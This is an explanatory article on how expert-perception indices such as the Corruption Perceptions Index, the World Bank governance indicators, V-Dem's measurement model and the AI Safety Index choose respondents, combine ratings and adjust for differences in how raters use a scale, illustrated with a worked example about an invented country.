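# Expert-perception indices of organisations' safety practices and the effect of who is asked

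## What an expert-perception index is

An expert-perception index is a ranking based on the judgements of chosen experts or business people rather than direct counts of conduct. The most familiar is the Corruption Perceptions Index, published every year by the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. It scores 182 countries and territories from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean), according to how experts and business people see the public sector there. Similar indices rank universities, hospitals, companies and now developers of artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known safety ranking of AI developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of specialists grades companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

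Mert Kartal points out in *Why measuring corruption is important* (2026), on the political science site Good Authority, that corruption indicators influence how donors allocate aid, what conditions lenders attach to loans and where firms invest. So it matters what an expert-perception index measures, and how much its scores depend on whom its makers asked.

### From a quality to a ranking

The makers of an index first decide which quality to rank. They then choose respondents, the people whose answers or grades determine the scores, and give them questions or evidence to assess. Finally, they combine the responses into one score for each organisation and publish the scores in order. A mistake in an early step carries through to the published ranking, even if the later calculations are careful.

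The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is a manual for building composite indices, which are single scores that combine several indicators or sources. (An indicator is one item on which an organisation or country is judged.) It divides the work into ten steps, many of them statistical, such as filling gaps in the data, putting indicators on a common scale, weighting them, and testing how much these choices affect the ranking. No step covers choosing whom to ask. An index made of judgements needs a separate step for this, because the choice matters as much there as the choice of data does in an index made of statistics.

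The handbook starts with defining the quality to be measured, under the heading "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". Transparency International's definition of corruption shows how much this step can affect the scores. *The ABCs of the CPI*, its guide to the index, lists bribery, the diversion of public funds, nepotistic appointments in the civil service and other public-sector failings as covered. The index leaves out money laundering, tax fraud, corruption in private business, and the lawyers and accountants who make corruption easier. A country with honest officials and a banking sector full of stolen foreign money could therefore score well. Transparency International gives this as one reason why a country's score might rise in a year of corruption scandals.

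Respondents can unintentionally narrow the definition further. In *Close but no Cigar* (2014), a review of ways to measure corruption, Paul Heywood and Jonathan Rose noted that the surveys behind the Corruption Perceptions Index draw mainly on business leaders and country experts. These respondents are most likely to think of corruption as the financial kind that affects businesses, whatever the official definition includes.

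Publication, the last step, also affects what readers take away. A country's rank can change merely because other countries have joined or left the list, so Transparency International tells readers to give more weight to the score, though headlines tend to report the rank.

### Why ask for perceptions at all

Transparency International says it measures perceptions because corruption consists largely of illegal acts that the people involved deliberately hide, and that come to light only through scandals or prosecutions. When it first published the Corruption Perceptions Index in 1995, the obvious alternative was to count court cases, but a country with honest prosecutors and a free press will produce more cases than one where nobody dares to investigate. Good Authority's article adds that official statistics do not record bribes, that favouritism rarely leaves a paper trail, and that the exposure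 of corruption can be selective and politically driven.

The same reason applies to AI developers, because much of what would show whether they handle risk well happens inside the company. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of spending on cybersecurity to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained system. Companies rarely disclose this spending, so the institute does not try to grade it and instead looks at how companies assess cybersecurity risks from their models.

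Hidden conduct is hard to count, but that does not show that the respondents can see it. A contractor who has had to pay an official knows something that no statistic contains, but an analyst abroad may know only what the newspapers have printed and what countries of that type are usually like. Heywood and Rose quote the political scientist Daniel Treisman's warning that the indices may capture inferences that respondents draw from conventional ideas about what causes corruption, not observations of how often it occurs. If so, a country could get a bad score partly because it is poor and its press is weak.

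Researchers can also get around the secrecy of corruption by asking citizens or firms whether an official has demanded a bribe from them, or by looking at conditions that make corruption easier, such as opaque budgets and courts that lack independence. Kartal's article describes weaknesses in both methods. Surveys of experience miss corruption among elites, which ordinary people never encounter, and frightened respondents under-report. Measures of conditions rely on imperfect proxies, and some of their components, such as judicial independence, are themselves expert ratings.

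### Perceived and measured conduct

Perceived conduct is what respondents believe an organisation does, while measured conduct is what someone finds it to do by counting, testing, auditing or inspecting. The reporting of safety incidents in hospitals is a clear example, because both kinds of data exist for the same hospitals.

English hospitals send reports of patient safety incidents to a national database, and their staff answer a yearly survey that includes questions about reporting. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) compared the two for acute hospital trusts, which run general hospitals. They calculated the rank correlation between staff perceptions of their trust, such as whether it encourages reporting, and a measured quantity, the number of reports the trust filed per 100 admissions. A rank correlation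 runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order).

The strongest correlation was 0.26, for the belief that the trust encourages reporting. Trusts where more staff believed this tended to file more reports, but the order of trusts on one measure accounts for only about 7% of the variation in their order on the other. The correlation for the belief that the trust acts to prevent further incidents was 0.13, too small to distinguish from chance. Even the share of staff who said they had reported an incident in the past month correlated with the official count at only 0.18. Some of this weakness must come from the measures, since the survey covered a median of about 400 staff per trust and their memory of one month, while the official count covered every department for a year.

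A hospital may have a high number of reports because it is dangerous or because it is honest. Howell and colleagues found no significant association between reporting rates and mortality, and concluded that regulators should not use the rates to judge how safe a hospital is. The count is a fair measure of how much staff report but a poor measure of safety, so a safety ranking should not be checked against it, and a belief about safety that differs from the count is not necessarily wrong.

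The same ambiguity appears in *Exploring Safety Culture in the ICU of a Large Acute Teaching Hospital*, a study of a single intensive care unit. Of the staff who responded, 98% rated safety as good or better, and 48% had filed no incident reports in the previous twelve months. The lack of reports could mean that little went wrong or that staff did not report what did. Eighteen staff added comments, and all but one of the comments were negative or asked for changes, most often about staffing.

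Regulation of AI has begun to separate evidence of what staff perceive from evidence of what a company does. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI can sign, lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk inside a company. One is anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and another is reporting channels that staff actively use and whose reports lead to appropriate action. A company could have one without the other. Staff of the National Health Service in England report a similar gap. In the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025), 71.5% felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but 56.8% believed that their organisation would act on a concern about patient safety. Both figures measure perceptions, so finding out what the organisations did would require tracking what happened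 to the concerns.

### Validity and reliability

Validity is how well a score reflects what it claims to measure. Reliability is how close the score would stay to the same value if somebody repeated the measurement. An index can be highly reliable but have little validity. For example, if ten experts all base their view of a company on the same flattering magazine profile, they will agree with one another and give the same answers next month, but they may all be wrong.

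Heywood and Rose suspect something like this of corruption indices, whose results they describe as possibly reliable "but not necessarily valid". They think the perceptions may reflect something real other than corruption. They also tested how much the Corruption Perceptions Index changes over time by comparing the scores of 91 countries in 2001 and 2012. The earlier scores explained about 89% of the variation in the later ones.

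That is remarkably steady for eleven years, and the figure fits two explanations. Corruption may have barely changed in any country relative to the others, in which case the index is accurate. Or conduct may have changed in some countries while their reputations did not, in which case the steadiness is a defect. We would expect the second if Kartal is right that perceptions change slowly and that a country may wait some time for real reforms to show in its score.

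Reliability is easier to check than validity, because the makers of an index can put the same questions to a second group of respondents and compare the answers. To check validity, they need independent evidence of the conduct, and they built the index because nobody had any. The OECD handbook advises builders to correlate a finished index with other relevant measures, but where the conduct is hidden, those measures are often perceptions too.

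### Opinion surveys and evidence panels

Expert-perception indices are produced by two different procedures, which readers often confuse. One is the opinion survey, which asks respondents what they already think. They draw on their memory, their contacts and whatever they have read, and nobody else can inspect the basis for a given answer. Most of the material behind the Corruption Perceptions Index is similar. Transparency International combines at least three of thirteen outside sources for each country. Many of these sources are questionnaires for experts or business people, though some are ratings by an institution's own analysts.

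In an evidence panel, staff collect documents, test results and news reports on each organisation, arrange them under indicators, and give the same file to every member of a named panel. These respondents, called reviewers, read the file and give grades. The AI Safety Index is an evidence panel and does not poll the field for its opinion of companies such as Anthropic or Meta. Some of the confusion comes from its "company survey", a questionnaire in which the companies describe their own practices. Their answers go into the file as evidence.

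The file gives every reviewer the same starting point, and because the Future of Life Institute publishes it, a reader who doubts a grade can check the material behind it. The grades are still judgements. Staff choose the indicators and the evidence, and reviewers decide how much each indicator should count within a domain, the group of indicators that receives one grade. The institute accepts that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their grades. Reviewers who work on AI safety also already have opinions of these companies, so their grades are likely to reflect some of what an opinion survey collects.

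An index's makers can leave less room for judgement by using a detailed checklist. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria and gave their reasons for every score. They say reasonable evaluators could still disagree over whether a passage meets a criterion "partially" (25% on their scale) or "moderately" (50%).

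### Culture, practice and disclosure

A ranking of organisations "on safety" may be about their safety culture, their safety practices or their disclosure. Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk when nobody outside is watching. The term comes from the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety Culture* defines it as the characteristics and attitudes that make safety an overriding priority and ensure it gets the attention it deserves. Safety practices are what the organisation does, such as testing a product before release, giving certain people the power to stop a release, and following up after an incident. Disclosure is what it tells the public about those practices.

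The three often go together, but not always. A developer might test its models thoroughly and publish two pages about it, while a competitor that tests little publishes eighty. A company might have excellent written procedures that its staff have learned to work around. Culture is the hardest to observe. The agency's leaflet *Culture for safety* describes visible behaviour as only the superficial level of culture, with shared assumptions underneath that an investigator has to infer from what people do and the norms they express.

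Outsiders mostly see what companies disclose, so a ranking presented as a measure of safety practices can end up measuring disclosure instead. The Future of Life Institute presents its index as a way of making companies' safety practices visible and comparable, so that concern for their reputation pushes companies to do better, but its evidence is mainly public. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that this makes poor transparency hard to tell from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It adds that its attention to documentable practices may undervalue safety culture. The OECD handbook recommends that builders choose indicators based on what they want to measure, not on what is available. Rankers of AI companies can only partly follow that advice, and the institute says it designed its indicators around the limits on information.

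The problem applies more fully to Stelling and colleagues because they read only the companies' published frameworks. They state that their method can underrate a company with strong internal practice and thin documents, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. Their example of a broken promise is xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Even when they rate risk culture, they can assess only what a company has written about it.

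Stelling and colleagues argue that a low score is a fair verdict on the framework as written, because the criteria cover things a company ought to state in public. That seems right, but a score's validity depends on what it is used to claim. Anthropic had the highest score of the twelve companies, 34%, for the May 2025 version of its framework. That score is a good measure of what Anthropic had then publicly committed to. Anyone who uses it to judge how safely Anthropic works must also assume that the company's documents are a good guide to its conduct, which Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check without independent audits.

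## How separate ratings are combined into one score

Index makers usually have several ratings of each organisation or country. These ratings disagree and often use different scales, so the makers need a rule for combining them into one number. The Corruption Perceptions Index is a useful example because its publisher, Transparency International, makes its rule public. The *Corruption Perceptions Index Technical Methodology Note* (2025) gives the formulas for the 2024 index, and *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* describes the sources for the latest edition, which follows the same steps. Outsiders can repeat the averaging but not all the steps before it, because Transparency International may not release private providers' original scores.

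### Which sources count

The index's 13 outside sources come from 12 institutions. A source qualifies if its publisher documents a sound method, rates several countries on the same scale, repeats the ratings at least every two years, and asks about public-sector corruption or measures to prevent it. The scale needs at least four points to distinguish between countries. There is no minimum number of countries. S&P Global, a business information company, rates 207 countries and territories, while the Political and Economic Risk Consultancy, which surveys executives in Asia, covers 16 plus the United States.

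The sources use different scales. The Economist Intelligence Unit gives whole numbers from 0 (very low corruption) to 4 (very high). The World Economic Forum asks executives how common various bribes are, from 1 (very common) to 7 (never). The academic project Varieties of Democracy produces a continuous score from 0 to 1, where higher means more corruption. The sources also differ in age. The S&P ratings in the 2025 index date from the last three months of 2023, so nothing a government did in 2024 could have affected them.

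### Putting the ratings on one scale

Transparency International first multiplies the ratings by −1 in the three sources where a high number means more corruption. It then applies the same formula to every rating:

rescaled score = 45 + 20 × (rating − source mean) / source standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out a source's ratings are, so the fraction shows how far a country is above or below the average, in units that do not depend on the original scale. The 45 and the 20 are the mean and standard deviation of the index in 2012. Transparency International keeps them fixed, and takes each source's mean and standard deviation from a baseline year, so that readers can compare scores over time. If it recalculated the mean every year, a worldwide improvement would not show up in the scores. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 100 become 100.

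Some sources cover only part of the world. The African Development Bank rates 54 African countries, and one set of ratings from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, covers 30 members of the EU and the OECD. If Transparency International used the mean of only the countries each source covers, an average African country and an average rich one would both get 45. To prevent this, it estimates the ratings each source would have given the countries it leaves out, using linear regression on the sources that cover at least half the countries in the index (seven sources in 2024). It calculates each source's mean and standard deviation from the real and estimated ratings together, then discards the estimates, so a country's score uses only real ratings.

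The baseline sometimes has to be recalculated. Transparency International's *Technical Note on the Methodology* (2025) describes a recalculation after the World Economic Forum's own country totals replaced individual answers to its survey. Because of the recalculation, a single source's rescaled scores are not comparable before and after the change. Transparency International maintains that the overall scores remain comparable, because the new means and standard deviations did not differ significantly from the old ones.

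### A worked example

Suppose that four sources rate an invented country called Arvenia. All the figures below are made up, though the scales resemble real ones.

| Source | Scale | Rating | Source mean | Source standard deviation | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' risk rating | 0 to 4, high is corrupt | 3, reversed to −3 | −2.5 | 1.0 | 35 |
| Survey of executives | 1 to 7, high is clean | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 55 |
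| Academic assessment | 1 to 10, high is clean | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 40 |
| Second risk rating | 1 to 5, high is clean | 2.5 | 2.85 | 1.0 | 38 |

Arvenia's score is the simple mean of the last column, 42. The executives take a much kinder view than the three groups of analysts, and the published score hides that disagreement. Transparency International therefore reports a standard error with it, which it calculates from s, the standard deviation of the country's rescaled scores, n, the number of sources for that country, and N, the 13 sources in the whole index:

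standard error = (s / √n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

For Arvenia, s is 8.9 and n is 4, so the standard error is 3.9. The 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 36 to 48.

The second part of the formula makes the error smaller as n approaches 13, and a country with all 13 sources would have an error of zero. That makes sense for estimating the average of all 13 sources, but not for estimating how much corruption there is, since all 13 can be wrong. The interval reflects how much the sources disagree, so it doesn't show the range in which the true level of corruption probably lies.

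If the survey of executives had skipped Arvenia that year, the country's score would have been 38 instead of 42, although nothing there had changed. Lambsdorff (2008) also warned, in *The Methodology of the Corruption Perceptions Index 2008*, that scores can change because the list of sources has changed.

Transparency International also tests whether a country's score has changed significantly between two years by comparing the change with the spread of the sources. With four sources and Arvenia's spread in both years, the score would have to move by about 11 points for the change to be significant. The test is strict because it treats the two years as unrelated samples, even though mostly the same sources rate a country each time. It explains the advice in Transparency International's FAQ on the *Corruption Perceptions Index* that a change of one or two points is unlikely to be significant.

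### Why at least three sources

Lambsdorff's reason for the three-source minimum was that if one source performs badly, at least two others can balance it. However, he calculated that with three sources, a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time would contain it only about 65% of the time, against about 82% with seven. Transparency International has since changed its method, but its present multiplier of 1.645 suits large samples, and the usual textbook multiplier for three observations is 2.92. The published intervals for countries with few sources are therefore probably still too narrow.

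The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, examined the three-source minimum when it audited the index at Transparency International's invitation. In *Corruption Perceptions Index 2012 Statistical Assessment*, Saisana and Saltelli (2012) found that countries with three sources had significantly larger standard errors, on average, than countries with six or more. Raising the minimum to six would have removed 58 of the 176 countries. They defended the lower minimum on the grounds that errors did not differ significantly between countries with six sources and those with four, or between those with four and those with three. This argument is weak because differences too small to detect individually can add up to a detectable one. The loss of 58 countries is a better reason for keeping the minimum at three.

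### The World Bank's model

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators also cover corruption, but they do not give every source the same weight. The Bank combines 35 sources into six separate scores for more than 200 economies, one of them for control of corruption (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*). The Bank also screens its sources. In 2025 it dropped the Political and Economic Risk Consultancy, which the Corruption Perceptions Index still uses, on the grounds that its survey was designed to study individual countries in depth, not to compare them.

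The Bank's staff convert all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and fit this equation, separately for each of the six qualities:

y = α + β(g + ε)

Here y is the rating that one source gives one country in one year, and g is the country's true quality, which nobody observes. The error ε varies at random around zero with a variance of σ², and each source has its own σ². The constants α and β, also different for each source, allow for the fact that some sources are more generous than others or spread their ratings more widely. After undoing α and β, the staff average the ratings with these weights:

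weight of a source = (1/σ²) / (1 + the sum of 1/σ² over all the country's sources)

A source with a small error variance gets a large weight. Because of the 1 in the denominator, the weights add up to less than 1, and the remainder goes to the world average. An estimate based on little evidence therefore stays close to the average.

Suppose the model gives each of Arvenia's three groups of analysts an error variance of 0.25 and the survey of executives a variance of 1. Each analyst source then gets a weight of 4/14, while the survey, in which executives rated Arvenia favourably, gets only 1/14. If we simplify by treating the standardised ratings from the table as the model's adjusted ratings, Arvenia scores 39 instead of 42 on the scale of the Corruption Perceptions Index.

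The 2025 revision kept this structure but changed how the staff estimate the constants. They used to re-estimate α, β and σ² every year and fix the world average at zero, so a country's score could show only how it stood relative to others. They now use the same constants for each source from 1996 to 2024 and let the world average rise or fall. They also added a scale from 0 to 100, whose ends represent imaginary countries with the worst and the best possible rating from every source with global coverage. Using this method, Jiang and colleagues found a significant worldwide improvement in regulatory quality since 1996, but no clear trend in control of corruption.

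### Why agreement is not proof of accuracy

Nobody observes g, so the staff cannot measure a source's error directly and must infer it from how closely the source's ratings follow the pattern common to the others. A source that departs from that pattern gets a large σ² and little weight.

This works only if the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose several sources make the same error, u, and rate a country too low because their analysts all read the same press reports. Their ratings are then α + β(g + u + ε). The model cannot separate g from u, so its estimate of "true quality" includes the shared error. It also gives these sources more weight, because their agreement makes them look reliable. Arvenia's executives may be the only respondents who deal with its officials every week, in which case the model has reduced the influence of the best-informed source.

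Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that experts' judgements may overlap. They leave out the Corruption Perceptions Index because they exclude assessments that explicitly draw on existing data sources, but they cannot exclude analysts who have read the same newspapers. The index's own sources also overlap. Two of the 13 come from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, and the World Bank and the African Development Bank use almost identical questions.

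Lambsdorff argued that averaging still helps when sources are partly dependent. That is true, and there is a formula for how much it helps. If n ratings have independent errors, each with variance σ², their average has an error variance of σ²/n. If the errors of every pair of ratings correlate at r, the variance of the average is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The n ratings are then worth only this many independent ones:

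effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Seven respondents whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 1.75 independent ones. Thirteen count as 1.86, and no number of them would count as more than 2. At a correlation of 0.1, seven count as about 4.4. Index makers can therefore gain much more by finding respondents who make different mistakes than by adding more of the same kind. The formula applies to evidence panels as well as corruption surveys, because reviewers who all read the same file will all miss whatever it leaves out.

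r is the correlation between errors, but an index's makers can observe only the correlation between ratings. In 2008 the sources of the Corruption Perceptions Index correlated at 0.78 on average, which Lambsdorff took as a sign of reliability. Saisana and Saltelli took the high correlations in 2012 as a sign that the sources were measuring the same thing. But a correlation of 0.78 is compatible with very different amounts of error. If countries' true scores have a variance of 1, sources with independent errors of variance 0.28 would correlate at 0.78, and the average of seven of them would typically be wrong by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Sources whose errors had a variance of 1 and correlated at 0.56 would also correlate at 0.78, but the average of seven of them would typically be wrong by about four-fifths of a standard deviation.

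In 2006 Lambsdorff tested whether respondents were simply repeating the index's own published scores, which would be one source of shared error, and rejected the idea. Respondents could still share errors for other reasons, such as seeing the same news coverage or holding the same assumptions about poor countries.

Agreement was also much weaker where information was scarce. In 2008 the World Bank's ratings, which cover poorer countries, had a correlation of only 0.02 with the World Economic Forum's survey. Lambsdorff thought limited information about the countries might be the reason. A high average correlation across all countries is due in large part to agreement about countries that are easy to tell apart, such as Denmark and Somalia.

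### Testing a ranking by changing the method

Index makers could reasonably have made many of their choices differently, including the weights, how they fill gaps and how they combine the sources. An auditor can test how much each choice matters by changing it, recalculating the index and seeing how far the ranks move.

Saisana and Saltelli tested the method behind Transparency International's 2012 Corruption Perceptions Index, the first edition to use the present formula. They first replaced the regression that estimates missing countries' ratings with a different statistical method and recalculated every score. Of the 176 countries, 165 moved by fewer than five places, including 52 that kept the same rank.

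Saisana and Saltelli then removed one source at a time, for countries that would still have three left. For three-quarters of these countries, no single removal shifted their rank by more than four places. The most influential sources included the African Development Bank's ratings and the World Economic Forum's survey. Saisana and Saltelli concluded that no source dominates the index. Transparency International now tells readers, citing the Joint Research Centre, that neither the number of sources nor their composition meaningfully affects a country's score. That claim is too strong for individual countries, because a quarter of those tested could move by more than four places when one source was removed.

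They also used principal component analysis, a technique for finding a shared pattern in several sets of numbers, to check whether equal weights were reasonable. One pattern accounted for 78% of the variation in the six sources with the widest coverage, and all six followed it about equally closely. This supports equal weights if the pattern is corruption, but it could also be partly reputation, which the six sources would then reflect about equally too.

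In their audit, Saisana and Saltelli also judged that the United States, which scored 73 and ranked 19th, could count as equal to Chile and Uruguay, which scored 72 and ranked 20th. They found that Transparency International was overstating its standard errors by treating the 13 sources as a sample from a very large population. Correcting this cuts the error by 9% for a country with three sources and by half for one with ten. Transparency International adopted the correction in 2018, when Alvarez Diaz, Saisana and colleagues (2018) published a second audit for the Joint Research Centre. According to Transparency International, both audits showed the index to be coherent and balanced.

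Jiang and colleagues at the World Bank ran similar tests. When they left out each of their 35 sources in turn, the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.96 to 1.00. When they replaced the model's weights with equal ones, the correlation for 2024 was at least 0.97 for all six qualities.

These figures are high, but a particular country's score can still change enough to matter. Two sets of scores that correlate at 0.97 typically differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or about five points on the Corruption Perceptions Index. In 2012, five points separated Germany, in 13th place, from Japan, in 17th. None of these tests can detect an error that most of the sources share, because the ranking looks equally stable whichever source the auditor removes.

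### Simple averages or weights

Simple averaging is easy to follow and check. It needs no estimate of how good each source is, and Saisana and Saltelli saw no reason in principle to trust one of the sources more than another. A source also gets no extra weight for agreeing with the rest. But a careless source counts as much as a careful one, and equal weights do not give sources equal influence in practice. A source makes up a third of the score in a country with three sources and a tenth in a country with ten, and information repeated by two sources counts twice.

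Weighting sources by reliability reduces the influence of those whose ratings are mostly noise, which helps most when some sources are much noisier than others. It also gives an error estimate that accounts for the quality of each source. However, reliability here means agreement with other sources, so a well-informed source that disagrees with the common view loses influence when its information would have been most useful.

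The choice seems to matter little for a ranking of 200 countries, as the World Bank's comparison shows. It could matter more for a small panel, where one dissenting reviewer has a large share of the average. Before giving that reviewer less weight, the makers of an index would need evidence beyond the dissent itself that the reviewer is wrong. The best evidence would be a record of how well each respondent's past ratings matched measured conduct, but such records are scarce where conduct is hidden.

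## How indices adjust for respondents who use the scale differently

Two respondents can see the same conduct, agree about how good it is and still give it different grades, because one is stricter or draws finer distinctions. If an index's makers average the grades, they mix what respondents think of an organisation with what they take the grades to mean. Researchers call these differences in scale use "differential item functioning".

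Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), the academic project behind one of the sources of the Corruption Perceptions Index, publishes a detailed method for correcting differences in how respondents use the scale. Usually about five experts grade each country on many questions. One question asks how free people are from political killings, on a scale from 0 (systematic killings) to 4 (none). A 2 means killings happen "occasionally" and a 3 means there are "a few isolated cases". In *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (2026), Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues point out that five experts who all give a 3 may still disagree about how safe the country's people are.

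V-Dem's experts seem to use its scale differently. *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2018) examines the individual grades for Russia. All but one of the experts thought killings were more systematic under Stalin than under the tsars or in the last decades of communism, but they put the same periods at different levels. V-Dem's historical experts mainly rate the years before 1900. Many of them gave higher grades than the other experts for 1900 to 1920, which both groups rated. Pemstein and colleagues suggest that the historical experts were used to a period when most countries were worse.

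These differences distort results most when each respondent rates a different case. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) cites an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Kerala had the highest literacy and life expectancy of any Indian state, but its people reported the most illness, while people in Bihar, which had poor medical facilities, reported some of the least. Ranking the states by self-reported health would have nearly reversed their actual order.

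### The ordinal item response model

V-Dem uses an ordinal item response model, a type of model that comes from educational testing. ("Ordinal" means that the grades have an order but need not be equally far apart.) The model assumes that each case has a true quality, z, on a continuous scale. A respondent perceives z with some random error and then turns the perception into a grade using personal cut-off points. A perception between a respondent's cut-offs for 3 and 4, for instance, produces a 3. The probability that a respondent gives a particular grade is

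P(grade) = Φ((upper cut-off − z) / σ) − Φ((lower cut-off − z) / σ)

Here σ is the typical size of the respondent's errors, so a reliable respondent has a small σ. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The lowest grade has no lower cut-off and the highest has no upper one. The World Bank's model also allows for generous sources and for sources that spread their ratings widely, but it uses a straight line for each source. Separate cut-offs can also represent a respondent who is strict about the top grade and lenient about the rest.

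Suppose three respondents rate a country whose true quality is 1, on a scale where the average country is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The lenient respondent has cut-offs at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the strict one has each cut-off a full point higher. Both have a σ of 0.5. The erratic respondent has the lenient cut-offs but a σ of 2. The formula gives these chances of each grade:

| Respondent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
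|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0% | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Strict | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0% |
| Erratic | 11% | 12% | 17% | 20% | 40% |

The lenient and strict respondents are equally well informed, but their most likely grades are a point apart.

Researchers then use the model to work back from grades to quality. Suppose the lenient respondent gives Arvenia a 3 and the strict respondent gives Belmora, another invented country, a 3. The grades are equal, but if we know the cut-offs and start by assuming that each country is probably near the average, the best estimate of quality is 0.75 for Arvenia and 1.5 for Belmora. A 3 from the erratic respondent would support an estimate of only 0.2, because that respondent's grades give little information about a country.

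Nobody knows the cut-offs or the σs, so V-Dem's researchers estimate them together with the true qualities by looking for combinations of values that would make the actual grades likely. A computer draws 1,800 such combinations for each question, and the researchers report each country's median estimate and a range around it. The calculation takes a few hours to several days per question.

The model gives respondents a small σ if, after the adjustment for cut-offs, they agree with other respondents about which cases are better. Like the World Bank's model, it therefore cannot correct an error that respondents share. Repeated grades can also make respondents look more reliable than they are. Every expert has given many northern European countries the same top grades for the whole period since the Second World War, and V-Dem's experts would seem extraordinarily accurate if each year counted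 as a separate agreement. V-Dem therefore counts a period in which no expert changes a grade as a single observation.

### Respondents who rate several cases

Researchers can tell whether Belmora's respondent is stricter than Arvenia's only if both have rated the same case. If each rates only their own country, a strict respondent in a good country can give the same ratings as a lenient one in a mediocre country.

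V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate additional countries, either one over a long period or several for a single year, usually 2012. If Belmora's expert also grades Arvenia and gives it a 2 where the local expert gives a 3, that is some evidence that Belmora's expert is stricter. One pair of grades could differ by chance, so the evidence becomes useful only as shared ratings accumulate, and few experts know many countries well enough to provide them. In the data that Marquardt and Pemstein examined, the experts on a typical country had also rated 22 others between them, but about 4% of countries had no link to any other.

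### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues created shared cases that don't require anyone to know another country. They write anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases, and ask everyone to rate them on the same scale as the real ones. One set, which measures how much say people have in government, describes five people who lack clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who seems likely to win, Imelda is collecting signatures for a petition, and Jane thinks voting is futile because the government is certain to win. Toshiro's local leaders could act but have put industrial development first, and Moses cannot vote and suffers in silence. Respondents rate how much say each person has, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say", and answer the same question about themselves.

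Everyone reads the same vignettes, so differences in how people rate Alison or Moses show how they use the scale. The simplest correction replaces a person's rating of themselves with its position among their ratings of the vignettes. If two people both answer "some say" about themselves, but one rates Imelda higher than that and the other rates her lower, the second person probably has more influence.

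King and colleagues say the correction rests on two assumptions. The first is that respondents apply the same standards to the vignettes as to the real case. This would fail if, for instance, people who feel inferior demand more of themselves before claiming "a lot of say". The second is that respondents understand each vignette in the same way. This would fail if some think of influence through elections and others of influence through personal connections.

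V-Dem has included vignettes in its surveys since 2016. They name no country or year, and the researchers write each one to fall near the boundary between two grades, where a respondent's rating reveals most about their cut-offs. When experts put a question's vignettes in inconsistent orders, V-Dem rewrites them. In 2018 it replaced about a fifth of the worst-performing vignettes.

### What happens without shared cases

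Without enough shared cases, the model may produce plainly wrong results. V-Dem's researchers first made the usual starting assumption that each country is probably near the world average. Under this assumption, northern European countries with perfect grades but few links to the rest of the data drifted towards the middle of the scale. The estimate for the Netherlands fell in 2013–2014, the only period in which all its experts agreed that it was free from political killings.

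The researchers now start each country at its average grade, weighted by the experts' stated confidence, and the model adjusts this estimate where there is evidence that experts are strict or lenient. They also assume that experts on the same country have similar cut-offs, so a few experts who have rated other countries can help to estimate the cut-offs of the rest. These changes remove the absurd results, but a poorly linked country's score stays close to its plain average. Pemstein and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out problems in comparing such countries with others.

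### When the model beats a plain average

Nobody knows the true extent of political killings in every country, so researchers cannot check which method estimates it more accurately. Marquardt and Pemstein instead simulated experts whose errors they could control. They treated V-Dem's average ratings as the truth and kept the real pattern of who had rated which country. They then generated ratings under 21 conditions, which combined three levels of variation in experts' reliability with seven kinds of difference in how experts used the scale.

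When the simulated experts were similar to one another, the full model and the plain average did about equally well. As the experts became more different, the full model did better than the average. Its advantage was large when reliability varied so much that about 18% of the experts tended to give better grades to worse cases, and in that condition a model that ignored reliability did much worse. A simpler model, with one strictness figure per expert instead of separate cut-offs, did best only when experts were uniformly strict or lenient to an extreme degree.

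The results also depended on how many cases experts rated in common. In one version, every expert rated all years for each country they knew, which gave experts many more shared cases. The average then did about as well as the models when experts differed slightly in scale use and moderately in reliability. In another version, no expert rated more than one country. The models still beat the average, but their errors remained substantial where experts used the scale very differently.

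These results are good evidence that the model fixes the problems it was designed for, but weaker evidence about real respondents, because the simulated experts made independent mistakes and shared no bias. On V-Dem's real data, Kendall's rank correlation between the plain average and models that estimate reliability was between 0.72 and 0.82, which means the methods disagreed about the order of roughly one pair of cases in ten.

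### Errors at the ends of the scale

When respondents misjudge an organisation at either end of a scale, their grades can only err towards the middle. This pulls the average towards the middle, most of all for organisations that respondents know little about. Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018) argue in *When Experts Disagree* that index makers should consider using the median (the middle answer) or the mode (the most common answer) instead of the average.

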